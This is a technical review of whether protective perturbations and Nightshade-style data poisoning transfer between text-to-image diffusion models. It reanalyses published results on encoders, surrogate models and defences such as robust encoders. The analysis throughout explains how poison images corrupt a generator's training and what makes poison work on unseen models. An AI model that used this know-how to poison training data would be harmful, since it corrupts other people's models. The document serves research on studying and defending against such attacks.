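| Glaze | Features like those of the same artwork in another style | Encoder |
| AdvDM | A large error in noise prediction | Encoder and denoising network together |
| Mist | A large error and features like those of a pattern | Both |

The part of the model that a perturbation targets should affect how well it transfers. A perturbation aimed only at the encoder will produce the same wrong latent in every model with that encoder, whatever its denoising network. AdvDM's perturbation also depends on the errors of one particular denoising network, and another model's network may not make the same errors. Neither approach is guaranteed to work on a model with a different encoder.

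Liang and Wu came close to testing this, but they varied the method of imitating an artist, not the base model. They call an attack transferable if it works across imitation methods. They measured the share of 50 generated pictures that resembled the original Van Gogh paintings, which was about 90 per cent without protection. With textual inversion, which learns a new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged, attacking the noise prediction reduced the share to 2 per cent, and attacking the encoder reduced it to 4 per cent. With DreamBooth, which retrains the denoising network, attacking the noise prediction reduced the share to 38 per cent, and attacking the encoder reduced it to 26 per cent.

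With 50 pictures each, a gap of 12 points could be chance. The difference was much clearer when Liang and Wu cropped and resized the protected paintings before retraining. The share was then 58 per cent for the encoder attack but 96 per cent for the noise-prediction attack, which no longer gave any protection. This is some evidence that perturbations aimed at the encoder are less affected by changes to the denoising network, but it comes from one artist and one base model.

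*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) describes attacks computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as transferring perfectly to versions 1.5 and 2.1, which belong to the same model family. It also finds that altering a picture to reduce the noise-prediction loss, rather than increase it, protects the picture too, apparently by blurring it. Since opposite objectives can both spoil an imitation, a spoiled imitation on another model is weak evidence that the two models share any particular feature.

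### Glaze's tests with different encoders

The developers of Glaze tested transfer between separately trained encoders. They assumed that an imitator fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with its usual type of autoencoder, while the artist computes the protection on a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that represents a picture using a fixed set of codes. One VQ-VAE was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was also used to train the imitator's autoencoder. Another was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

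The artists rated the protection as successful more than 90 per cent of the time with either VQ-VAE. That figure was at least 93 per cent when the artist and the imitator used the same encoder, and about 4 per cent without protection. An automatic classifier placed at least 94 per cent of the imitations in a different genre from the original, compared with 96 per cent when the encoder was shared. The protection worked slightly better when the two encoders were trained on the same pictures.

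These results show that it is possible to mislead an encoder without access to it, but the scores were too close to the maximum to show how much strength the perturbation lost. In another test, with a shared encoder, artists still rated the protection successful 87 per cent of the time when only a quarter of the works had it. If removing three-quarters of the altered pictures lowers the success rate so little, a perturbation could lose much of its strength on a new encoder and still score 90 per cent.

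Noise alone probably doesn't explain the scores. The developers adapted Fawkes, a tool for blocking face recognition, and gave it the same LPIPS limit and the imitator's own encoder, but it succeeded only 41 per cent of the time. A direct comparison with random alterations would have been a better test. The artists also counted poor-quality imitations as successes, so their ratings don't show whether the imitations took on the intended target style. The developers tested fine-tuned models, not a base model.

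Two other results in the paper are weak evidence of transfer. Glaze succeeded about 97 per cent of the time on DALL·E-mega, a generator with a different architecture, but the developers had computed that protection on DALL·E-mega's own encoder. Glaze also succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time on scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service. The developers did not know which model the service used, but elsewhere in the paper they cite it as an example of what Stable Diffusion had made possible. If the service was running Stable Diffusion, the protection may not have had to transfer to a different model.

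### A borrowed assumption

Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade's objective makes use of the transferability between diffusion models, and they cite two papers for this, Bullseye Polytope and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Both papers study classifiers, and neither is very encouraging. Bullseye Polytope reports low success when the attacker lacks the victim's training data, and Schwarzschild and colleagues headed one finding "Black-box performance is low", where "black-box" refers to networks the attacker has not seen.

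Shan and colleagues also suggest that a stronger surrogate extracts more general features and so produces poison that transfers better. For this they cite the Fawkes paper and a 2018 study of image classifiers. The Glaze paper describes transferability between large models as "well-known" and cites five earlier works, none of them about image generators. But it also warns that attacks that work well on classifiers are much less effective on autoencoders.

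The assumption that poison transfers between generators therefore came from research on other kinds of model, where the evidence was mixed. Shan and colleagues then tested it on four generators, and reported success rates of at least 72 per cent when the poison was computed on one model and used against another.

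## Reading Nightshade's cross-model results

Shan and colleagues used each of four generators as both surrogate and victim, which gives sixteen combinations. In four of them, the attacker computes the poison on a clean copy of the victim. The other twelve test whether the poison transfers to a different model.

### The experiment

The researchers trained the first generator, a latent diffusion model called LD-CC, from scratch on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The other three were existing large models: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, a pixel-space model with no autoencoder. For these, the researchers used continued training, which means training a model further, here on newly collected pairs, some of them poisoned.

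The paper's test set has 121 concepts, made up of 91 everyday objects and 30 artistic styles. Each attack used 200 poison images. The researchers then asked the poisoned model for pictures of the attacked concept and had a classifier based on CLIP judge them. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with text, so it can classify a picture by finding the label that fits it best. An attack scored a success whenever the classifier chose any label other than the requested concept. (The classifier saw only the generated pictures, so it doesn't matter here that Nightshade's alterations often fail to fool CLIP-type filters.)

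The rows below show which model the attacker used to compute the poison, and the columns show which model trained on it. The averages leave out the four same-model results.

| Surrogate | Victim: LD-CC | Victim: Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim: SDXL | Victim: DeepFloyd | Average on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
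| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Average from other models | 88% | 81% | 78% | 84% | 83% |

The four same-model rates average 91 per cent and the twelve transfer rates about 83 per cent. The lowest, for poison from LD-CC used against SDXL, was 72 per cent. Unpoisoned models failed at most 8 per cent of the time in the paper's tests, so the attack clearly transferred to some degree in every combination.

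It is harder to say how much of the effect carried over, because 200 images is a large dose. In the same-model tests, 50 images gave a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, and 200 raised it above 84. The poison from LD-CC therefore needed 200 images to affect SDXL roughly as much as 50 images did in the same-model tests. On that reading, it lost up to three-quarters of its strength per image, although the success rate fell only from 91 to 72 per cent. The comparison is rough, but it shows why testing only at a single high dose makes transfer look stronger than it is. Results at 25 or 50 images would have been more informative.

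### Strong surrogates and weak victims

SDXL has the highest average as a surrogate and LD-CC the lowest, with a gap of 12 points, but the two averages cover different victims because each excludes the surrogate itself. SDXL's average leaves out the model that was hardest for other models' poison to corrupt, and LD-CC's leaves out the easiest.

Only Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd were tested with transferred poison from both SDXL and LD-CC. Against Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL's poison succeeded 85 per cent of the time and LD-CC's 76 per cent. Against DeepFloyd, the figures were 88 and 79 per cent. The gap is 9 points in both cases, so about a quarter of the apparent 12-point difference between SDXL and LD-CC came from testing their poison on different sets of models.

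The same correction can cover all four models at once. Suppose that each transfer rate is the overall average plus one number for the surrogate, $s_i$, and one for the victim, $v_j$:

$$\text{success rate}_{ij}\approx 82.7+s_i+v_j$$

The values below come from fitting the formula to the twelve transfer results by least squares, with each set of numbers constrained to sum to zero. The last two columns compare the formula's predictions for the same-model cases, which were left out of the fit, with the published rates.

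| Model | As surrogate ($s$) | As victim ($v$) | Same-model rate predicted | Same-model rate published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | −5.9 | +3.4 | 80% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 83% | 87% |
| SDXL | +3.8 | −3.8 | 83% | 91% |
| DeepFloyd | +0.6 | +1.9 | 85% | 90% |

For SDXL's poison against Stable Diffusion 2, for example, the formula gives 82.7 + 3.8 − 1.5, or 85 per cent, which is the published figure. The formula comes within about one point of all twelve transfer results. Its seven adjustable numbers explain some of that accuracy, but a fit this close is still surprising.

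If two of the models had unusually similar features, poison should transfer between them better than each model's overall results predict. No pair shows this. If a single pair had a 10-point advantage, the predictions would be off by about 3 points, and the table shows no errors that large. With only four models, though, several such advantages and disadvantages could cancel out, so this is weak evidence against special similarity between any two of them.

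Knowing the exact victim model raised attack success by 4 or 5 points for Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd, 8 for SDXL and 16 for LD-CC. So poison made with LD-CC worked very well against LD-CC but comparatively poorly against the other models. Any explanation of the table has to account for this as well as for SDXL's success.

LD-CC's vulnerability is easier to explain because its million training pairs contained an average of 2,260 clean images related to each attacked concept, while the pretrained models had already learned each concept from an average of about 986,000. The column averages therefore reflect both how well a perturbation misleads the victim model's features and how much clean training the poison has to outweigh.

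### Does SDXL have more general features?

Shan and colleagues write that poison from SDXL transfers significantly better, probably because SDXL is a better-performing model and "extracts more generalizable image features". Their table supports this less strongly than they suggest.

On the victim models they have in common, SDXL's poison scored only 3 and 2 points higher than Stable Diffusion 2's, and 3 and 4 points higher than DeepFloyd's. In the same kind of comparison, LD-CC's poison scored 5 to 9 points lower than that of each other surrogate. The table therefore shows one clearly weak surrogate and three that are fairly close together, so the main question is why LD-CC did badly. Its small training set is an obvious possible cause, but that could have weakened its poison in several ways.

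DeepFloyd's results fit poorly with any explanation based on general performance. Its developers reported a better score than leading rivals on a standard test of picture quality, yet poison made with DeepFloyd transferred no better than poison made with Stable Diffusion 2. DeepFloyd was one of only four surrogates, so this exception makes up a quarter of the evidence.

A model can also generate good images without extracting general features. In a latent diffusion model, Nightshade manipulates features that come from the autoencoder. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, states that "visual feature" means the latent that the autoencoder extracts. But much of a generator's quality comes from its denoising network, text encoder and training data. A larger denoising network can produce better images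 of dogs without changing the features that the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

When Ding and colleagues poisoned many concepts at once, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 deteriorated faster than Stable Diffusion 1.5. They suggested that training on high-quality pictures had left the newer encoders or decoders overfitted, or lacking in "generalizable interpretation". SDXL's developers did retrain its autoencoder on such pictures, though this could instead have made its features more general.

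This doesn't refute the earlier explanation, because the suspicion is mainly about decoders that turn an abnormal latent into something useless, and a model can have a poor decoder and a good encoder. According to the paper, Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same encoder as version 1.5, so the encoder can't have made version 2.1 more fragile. Still, neither paper measured how general SDXL's features are, and the laboratory has now used the same training on high-quality pictures to argue for a weakness.

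### Better anchor images

The surrogate also generates the anchor images, and differences in their quality could produce the same pattern. A model trained on a million pairs will often draw a worse cat than one trained on hundreds of millions. If LD-CC's cats are blurred or oddly shaped, its perturbations will pull the dog photographs toward blurred or odd cats. Other models would find these less useful as examples of a cat, even if their encoders responded to every perturbation exactly as LD-CC's does. LD-CC itself might learn from them easily because they resemble what it already draws. Poor anchor images and unusual encoder features would each explain both halves of LD-CC's record, so the table can't be used to tell which is responsible.

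A test that separates them needs to swap only the anchors:

| | Anchor images from LD-CC | Anchor images from SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed with LD-CC's encoder | The published attack from LD-CC | Tests whether better anchors repair it |
| Perturbation computed with SDXL's encoder | Tests whether worse anchors spoil it | The published attack from SDXL |

The tester would use the same dog photographs, captions and perturbation budget throughout, and attack a third model, such as Stable Diffusion 2. If success varies mainly across the columns, the anchors explain SDXL's advantage. If it varies mainly across the rows, the encoder explains it, and the claim about general features becomes much more credible. The anchors and the encoder could also both contribute.

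The attacker also uses the surrogate's text encoder to choose the captions, so holding them fixed would remove another difference. Resolution should be controlled too, because a perturbation may weaken when a victim's training program resizes the image. SDXL's standard output is 1,024 pixels on each side, larger than that of most earlier latent models.

### General damage also counts

The success rate in the table is untargeted, so a high value doesn't show whether the victim model learned the attacker's replacement. It can also reflect damage to the whole model, as the follow-up paper shows. Ding and colleagues trained SDXL further on 50,000 pairs in which 100 concepts each had 40 mislabelled pictures. The share of generated pictures that matched their prompts fell from 88 per cent to 56 per cent for the poisoned concepts, and fell to 56.5 per cent for concepts that nobody had attacked.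 The researchers call this "implosion". A tester who checked only the poisoned concepts would have recorded a 44 per cent failure rate and credited it to the attack on those concepts, even though the others had declined about as much.

Part of that similarity may come from a lenient measure. The researchers counted a picture as matching if its CLIP score exceeded a threshold that 90 per cent of pictures from an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 would pass. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, they used a trained classifier instead and got a much sharper contrast. With 10 classes poisoned, the classifier recognised the requested object in 1 per cent of pictures for those classes and 72 per cent for the others. With 100 classes poisoned, the figures were 0 and 19 per cent, so the damage had spread to most pictures of the unpoisoned classes.

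*Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a paper on planting many hidden triggers in one generator, describes the same collapse. It attributes the collapse partly to interference between poisoned concepts whose words compete for the same regions of a picture.

How much this affects Nightshade's table depends on how many attacked concepts shared a model. Training LD-CC separately for each of the 121 concepts, at eight days per run, would take 968 days of processor time for one cell of the table. If several concepts shared a run, some of the measured success on each could be a side effect of poisoning the others.

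General collapse is a less likely explanation when only one concept per model is attacked, because Ding and colleagues found that poisoning a single concept had minimal influence on the rest. In one of their examples, 200 poison images among 20,000 pairs linked "bird" to chandeliers, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a chandelier when prompted for a bird. The model's cross-attention map, which shows the parts of a picture it associates with a word, outlined the chandelier for "bird". This is good evidence that a feature-space poison can install the intended replacement, but it comes from one model. A poison that fits its target model less well may produce fewer chandeliers and more smeared images. Nightshade's table doesn't show how often the intended replacement appeared in the transfer cases, where the difference between replacement and smearing matters most.

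Scoring some unattacked words in each poisoned model would have helped. These words would need to be unrelated to the attacked word, because Nightshade's effect spreads to related concepts. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that poison against "dog" also degrades "wolf" and "puppy", and attributes this to the three words' closeness in the model's representation of language.

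### Noise, training data and DeepFloyd

The table has no repeated runs or error bars. Its regularity suggests that chance had little effect on individual cells, since large random errors would have spoiled the close fit. But luck could have raised SDXL's whole row without spoiling the fit, if the model happened to generate an especially good set of anchor images or the researchers happened to perturb an easy set of photographs for it. That could easily explain a gap of 2 or 3 points between surrogates, but probably not LD-CC's deficit of 5 to 9 points, which recurs against every victim.

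The table also doesn't include random alterations of equal size, so the retained effect $R$ can't be calculated from it. The paper's test of Glaze is a partial substitute. Glaze's alterations have a similar kind of visual limit, but it took about 800 Glaze images to poison a concept. If any alteration of that size could ruin a concept, 200 should have been enough. Most of the transferred poison's effect therefore probably comes from its design, though the exact share is unknown.

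The paper is inconsistent about the number of clean images used in continued training, giving 100,000 in the main text and 50,000 in the appendix. If attacked concepts are about as common in the new data as in LD-CC's training set, 100,000 images would include roughly 226 clean pictures related to each concept, and 50,000 would include about 113. The 200 poison images would then make up 47 per cent of the new material on that concept with the larger set and 64 per cent with the smaller. The discrepancy shouldn't distort the comparison between surrogates, because every poison faced the same dilution on a given victim. The amount of clean data does affect how far the absolute rates apply to a company that trains on more of it.

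Nightshade's objective requires an image feature extractor, but DeepFloyd has no autoencoder to supply one, and Shan and colleagues do not specify which features they used instead. The DeepFloyd row is therefore hard to interpret, because the perturbation might target activity inside the denoising network or the output of some separate encoder. The DeepFloyd column is clearer because it shows what happened when that model trained on poison from the other three. Half of the twelve transfer results involve DeepFloyd, but leaving them out lowers the headline average only from 83 to 82 per cent.

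### No independent rerun

No outside team appears to have published a rerun of this cross-model test. The table has stood since 2023 on one laboratory's work.

The closest thing to a replication is a study by Ding and colleagues, which shares several authors with Nightshade and covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Its results for the two newer models come from mislabelled poison, which pairs pictures of one concept, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, with captions for another. Those pictures contain no perturbation that could fail on a different encoder, so the results don't show whether Nightshade's perturbations transfer. The study also used Nightshade's released code to make feature-space poison for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found that more concepts had to be poisoned this way than by mislabelling to cause the same general damage.

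Outside criticism of Nightshade has mostly addressed whether its alterations can be detected and removed before training, rather than whether the poison transfers between models. The University of Cambridge publicised weaknesses of this kind in 2025. Removing the alterations would defeat the poison whether or not it transfers.

The released code makes a rerun feasible. In twelve of the table's sixteen cells, the victim is a pretrained model that needs only continued training, so an outside group could repeat most of the table without training a new generator for every attack. Running the attacks with 50 images as well as 200, and counting how often the destination concept appears, would be more informative than an exact repetition.

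## Checking whether the two models share an encoder

Nightshade's perturbations appear to work mainly by misleading the surrogate's encoder, so success on a victim model with the same encoder would show only that both models use the same component. A shared encoder is the main alternative to a shared feature space as an explanation for transfer, and it is fairly easy to check for in open models.

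### Which models share an encoder

*SDXL* (2023), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion XL, also describes the autoencoders of earlier versions. For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers kept version 1's encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder. For SDXL, they kept the architecture but trained a new autoencoder from scratch, on batches of 256 pictures instead of 9.

Later models have encoders with more latent channels, meaning the latent holds more numbers at each position of its grid. Developers list the number of channels in the configuration files they publish with a model.

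| Model | Encoder | Latent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | The original | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | The same as in 1.x, with a fine-tuned decoder | 4 |
| SDXL | The same architecture, trained again from scratch | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.x | A new encoder with more channels | 16 |
| FLUX.1 | Trained from scratch by another company, Black Forest Labs | 16 |
| FLUX.2 | Trained from scratch again, with more channels | 32 |

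Two models with different numbers of latent channels can't share an encoder, but models with the same number may still have different encoders. SDXL has four channels, like Stable Diffusion 1.5, and FLUX.1 has 16, like Stable Diffusion 3, but the encoders in each pair have different weights.

The best check is to compare the encoders' weights. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), a study of how to fake the hidden marks that identify AI-generated pictures, reports that the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Common Canvas matched to within 0.001 in every layer. Although the two models come from different developers, testing whether an attack transfers between them would therefore test it on only one encoder.

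The researchers also passed 100 photographs through several encoders and compared the latents. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, Common Canvas and Waifu Diffusion produced very similar latents. SDXL's encoder was similar to that of PixArt-Σ, another separately developed generator. Forged marks tended to transfer better between models with similar encoders, but similarity did not explain all the differences.

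Two separately trained encoders might store the same information in different channels, so a direct comparison of their latents can miss a resemblance. The measure $q$ avoids this problem because it uses only distances within the victim's latent space. It shows how far a perturbation moves a dog photograph toward the cat image.

In Nightshade's cross-model table, poison transferred well between Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL in both directions. A shared encoder can't explain this, because the two models' encoders were trained separately. The encoders have the same architecture, though, and might still respond similarly.

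LD-CC's encoder is harder to identify. Training a latent diffusion model "from scratch" can mean training only the denoising network for an existing autoencoder, so LD-CC might have the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. But poison transferred between those two models no better than expected from their overall results. Either they have different encoders, or sharing one made little difference when the attacker used 200 images.

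### How easily perturbations mislead an encoder

Several experiments suggest that the encoder is the weak point of a latent diffusion model. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard (a protective perturbation that attacks the encoder). After putting changes in the picture and the latent on a common scale, they found that the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the picture.

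They then decoded the altered latents without any denoising. The resulting pictures already had much the same blurs and patterns as the finished edits, so most of the damage had occurred before denoising. Finally, they skipped the encoder and altered the latents directly, with a budget almost ten times the one used for pixels. The denoising network still made reasonable noise predictions.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with fine-tuning in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. An attacker normally computes a perturbation by following gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the attack's objective. Yang and colleagues removed the encoder from this calculation, altered the latents directly and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The altered latents showed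 unexpected changes of style when decoded, and the fine-tuned model roughly reproduced the decoded images, with little further damage. The attack was therefore much weaker without the encoder's gradients, though the evidence is a small experiment illustrated with example pictures. The result also suggests that a denoising network learns faithfully from whatever latents it receives, as Nightshade requires.

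Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, also attribute the vulnerability to the encoder, partly because the same kinds of attack barely affected diffusion models without one.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) names the denoising network as the most vulnerable part, because perturbations designed to disrupt that network's internal features spoiled edits far more than perturbations designed to disrupt the encoder's output. The attacker in those tests altered pixels, so the calculation could still use the encoder's gradients to reach the denoising network. This result and the earlier findings it seems to contradict can therefore both be true. The denoising network may be the most damaging target, while the encoder lets small pixel changes reach it.

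Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, measured the sensitivity of five encoders. These encoders don't output a single latent. They output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in it, and the program draws the latent at random:

$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot n$$

Here $n$ is random noise and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For each of the two outputs, Qiu and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change:

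$$K=\max_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{\lVert E(x_1)-E(x_2)\rVert}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert}$$

| Encoder | Sensitivity of the mean | Sensitivity of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, variant "D16" | 0.88 | 12.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 |
| SDXL, retrained variant "EQ" | 0.87 | 3.91 |

The "D16" encoder is probably not the ordinary one from Stable Diffusion 2, which should have the same values as Stable Diffusion 1.

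All the values for the mean are below 1, so the encoders shrink changes, whereas Xue and colleagues found that they magnify them up to tenfold. Much of this disagreement could come from how change is measured. A four-channel latent has a 48th as many numbers as the photograph has colour values. If Qiu and colleagues used the usual measure, the square root of the sum of squared changes, an encoder can shrink that total while increasing the typical change per number. With a constant of 0.67, the typical change could grow by a factor of up to $0.67\times\sqrt{48}\approx 4.7$.

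The latent's spread is on average eight times as sensitive as its mean, and VOID's protective perturbation exploits this by making the latent more random. That approach would be of little use to Nightshade, which has to move the mean.

Qiu and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder to compare the latents of protected pictures with those of the originals. With existing methods, the similarity averaged about 0.65, where 1 means the latents point in the same direction, and the protected latents were not much like the intended targets. A perturbation may therefore move a latent only part of the way toward its target, even on a familiar encoder.

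They argue that diffusion noise weakens the perturbation further, to about a fifth of its original size at step 700. But adding noise shrinks the rest of the latent by the same factor, so the perturbation is no weaker relative to the picture.

None of these measurements shows whether a perturbation moves two encoders' latents in the same direction. The encoders of Stable Diffusion 1 and 3 are almost equally sensitive to changes in the mean, but a perturbation that moves a dog image's latent toward a cat's in one encoder might move it in an unrelated direction in the other.

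### Transfer between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 have the same encoder but different denoising networks, so tests between them show how much transfer a shared encoder can explain. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reports that perturbations computed on version 1 worked well on version 2, but those computed on version 2 hardly worked on version 1.

Each model received altered pictures with an editing instruction, and CLIP scored how well the results matched the instruction. The table shows how many points each attack lowered the score relative to clean pictures, so larger numbers mean more disruption.

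| Part of the model attacked | From 1.5, tested on 1.5 | From 1.5, tested on 2.1 | From 2.1, tested on 2.1 | From 2.1, tested on 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| Denoising network | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.05 | 0.80 |
| Decoding stage | 1.57 | 2.56 | 4.42 | 0.67 |

Random noise lowered the score by 0.56 points on version 1.5 and 0.26 on version 2.1. Relative to this baseline, attacks on the denoising network retained 77 per cent of their effect when transferred from version 1.5 to 2.1, but only 6 per cent in the other direction. Attacks on the encoder scored almost the same whichever version the attacker used, as expected if the two versions share an encoder, but these attacks were only slightly stronger than noise.

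A shared encoder alone can't explain the asymmetry, because it is equally shared in both directions. The paper attributes the asymmetry to version 2 inheriting version 1's defects and adding new ones, which assumes that the developers built version 2 by training version 1 further. According to version 2's model card, however, they trained its denoising network from scratch. Version 2 did inherit the encoder, but the asymmetry appears only when the calculation goes beyond the encoder.

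Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, offer a better explanation. They argue that version 2.1's denoising network is a poor surrogate because it is not smooth. A network with loss $L$ is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than $\beta$ allows:

$$\lVert\nabla L(x_1)-\nabla L(x_2)\rVert_2\le\beta\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2$$

If $\beta$ is large, a tiny change to the picture can abruptly change the best way to alter its pixels. The attacker may then find a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the surrogate and fails on a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and this bound rises as the surrogate becomes smoother. Calculating $\beta$ directly would have taken too much computing power, so they used gradient size as a substitute. On versions 1.4 and 1.5, the gradients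 became much smaller at the noisier steps of diffusion, while on version 2.1 they stayed comparatively large throughout.

To test the idea, they restricted AdvDM to steps 800 to 900, where version 1.4 is smooth. They measured disruption by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the features a classifier extracts from them. Perturbations computed on version 1.4 disrupted version 2.1 more than those computed on version 2.1 itself, raising its FID by 56 points rather than 6. An attack on the encoder alone raised the FID by 38 points when computed on version 1.4 and by 35 when computed on version 2.1.

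Smoothness doesn't fully explain the earlier results, in which attacks computed on version 2.1's denoising network worked well on version 2.1 and failed only on version 1.5. The two papers used different attacks, so version 2.1 could be a poor surrogate for more than one reason.

The explanation also may not apply to poisoning. When Chen and colleagues tested textual inversion, which learns a new word from the altered pictures, perturbations computed at the noisier, smoother steps worked worse instead of better. They suggest that pictures used for fine-tuning act as poisoned data, and that perturbing them works differently from perturbing pictures that a finished model edits.

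Version 2's failure as a surrogate also depends on the attack. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a perturbation that targets features deep inside the denoising network. This perturbation transferred among versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 in every direction with little loss of effectiveness.

### Replacing only the encoder

Zhao and colleagues changed the denoising network and the encoder separately in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. They computed six protective perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model, which repaints part of a picture, with a budget of 16. They then tested the same pictures on Stable Diffusion 2.0's inpainting model, which has the same encoder but a different denoising network.

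In a separate test, they retrained the encoder. They took about 2,000 pictures, added random noise to them and trained a copy of the encoder, $\tilde E$, to give each noisy picture the latent that the original encoder $E$ gave the clean one:

$$\min_{\tilde E}\ \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert \tilde E(x+\eta)-E(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $d$ is the number of values in the latent. The training took about an hour on one graphics card, used no protected pictures and left the decoder unchanged.

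The table gives the FID between edits of protected pictures and edits of the unprotected originals, so a higher number means the protection disrupted editing more.

| Protective perturbation | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 67.5 | 33.7 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 68.0 | 33.6 |
| SDS, a faster relative of AdvDM | 42.6 | 40.6 | 30.6 |
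| AdvDM | 60.4 | 56.1 | 39.6 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 45.8 | 25.9 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| None | – | – | 26.7 |

The perturbations disrupted version 2.0 almost as much as version 1.5, and slightly more on average when the edits were compared pixel by pixel. PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder, lost less than 4 per cent of its FID on version 2.0. DiffusionGuard, which targets the early stages of denoising, and AdvPaint, which is designed for inpainting, each lost about 14 per cent. Zhao and colleagues computed no perturbations on version 2.0, so they did not test the asymmetry.

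They conclude that protective perturbations remain effective only when the editor matches the surrogate. Their figures for version 2.0 contradict this unless models with the same encoder count as matching.

Retraining the encoder had a much larger effect. It altered even clean pictures somewhat, so the last row shows an FID of 26.7. Protected pictures scored close to that, and DiffusionGuard's scored slightly lower. With the budget halved to 8, all six perturbations scored between 25.2 and 27.5, about the same as no protection.

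Zhao and colleagues take such a failure as a sign that a perturbation depends heavily on one particular encoder. That conclusion is too strong, because they trained the new encoder specifically to ignore noise. The perturbation might work much better on an encoder that another company trained for ordinary use. Retraining the same encoder for the same length of time on clean pictures would have shown how much of the effect came from the noise.

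Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade itself in this way in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder on 100,000 pictures. For each picture, the training program first searched for the perturbation, within a budget of 8, that most damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction, then adjusted the encoder so that the autoencoder would reconstruct the altered picture correctly. An additional loss term kept the latents of clean pictures close to the original ones, so that existing denoising networks could still use them.

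The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, some of them poisoned, once with the ordinary encoder and once with the robust one. They used Nightshade's official code but replaced its LPIPS limit with a cap on pixel changes. They tested eight pairs of attacked word and destination concept, such as cake to car and car to cake, and generated 100 pictures from each poisoned model. They counted an attack as successful when a picture's CLIP similarity to its prompt was below 0.25.

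With the ordinary encoder, the attack succeeded easily even when only a small share of the pictures were poisoned. With the robust encoder, its success rate stayed low. With 100 poisoned pictures, 1 per cent of the training set, it stayed low even when the researchers raised the budget to 15, almost twice the level used in the encoder's training. Lee and colleagues plot these success rates but don't list the numbers. They do list FIDs for editing protected pictures, which the robust encoder reduced from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze.

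This is the most direct evidence that Nightshade works through the encoder, since the two models differed in nothing else. It also shows that similar latents for clean pictures don't guarantee transfer. The robust encoder treats ordinary photographs much as the original does, so a comparison like the one with 100 photographs could rate the two as very similar, even though the poison works on only one of them. A tester who wants to predict transfer also needs to compare how encoders respond to perturbed pictures.

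The experiment does not show why the poison failed. Lee and colleagues do not specify which encoder they used to compute it. If they used the ordinary one, the perturbations may not have transferred, and an attacker with access to the robust encoder might still succeed. Or it may be that no perturbation within the budget can mislead the robust encoder. Testing poison computed on the robust encoder would distinguish between these explanations. Training the model on unaltered but mislabelled pictures would show whether it could still learn a wrong link.

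## Testing models that have no encoder

If the encoder is the weak point of a latent diffusion model, small alterations to images should have little effect on a generator that works directly on pixels. Xue and Chen found this when they used already trained models, including DeepFloyd, to edit pictures. However, Nightshade's poison reportedly corrupted DeepFloyd about as easily as the latent models.

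### Attacks computed on pixel-space models

Xue and Chen compared three latent diffusion models with three pixel-space ones. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, an early diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion, a U-Net also trained on ImageNet, and the first two stages of DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd is a cascade of three models. Stage I draws a 64-by-64-pixel picture from the caption, stage II enlarges it to 256 by 256, and stage III to 1,024 by 1,024.

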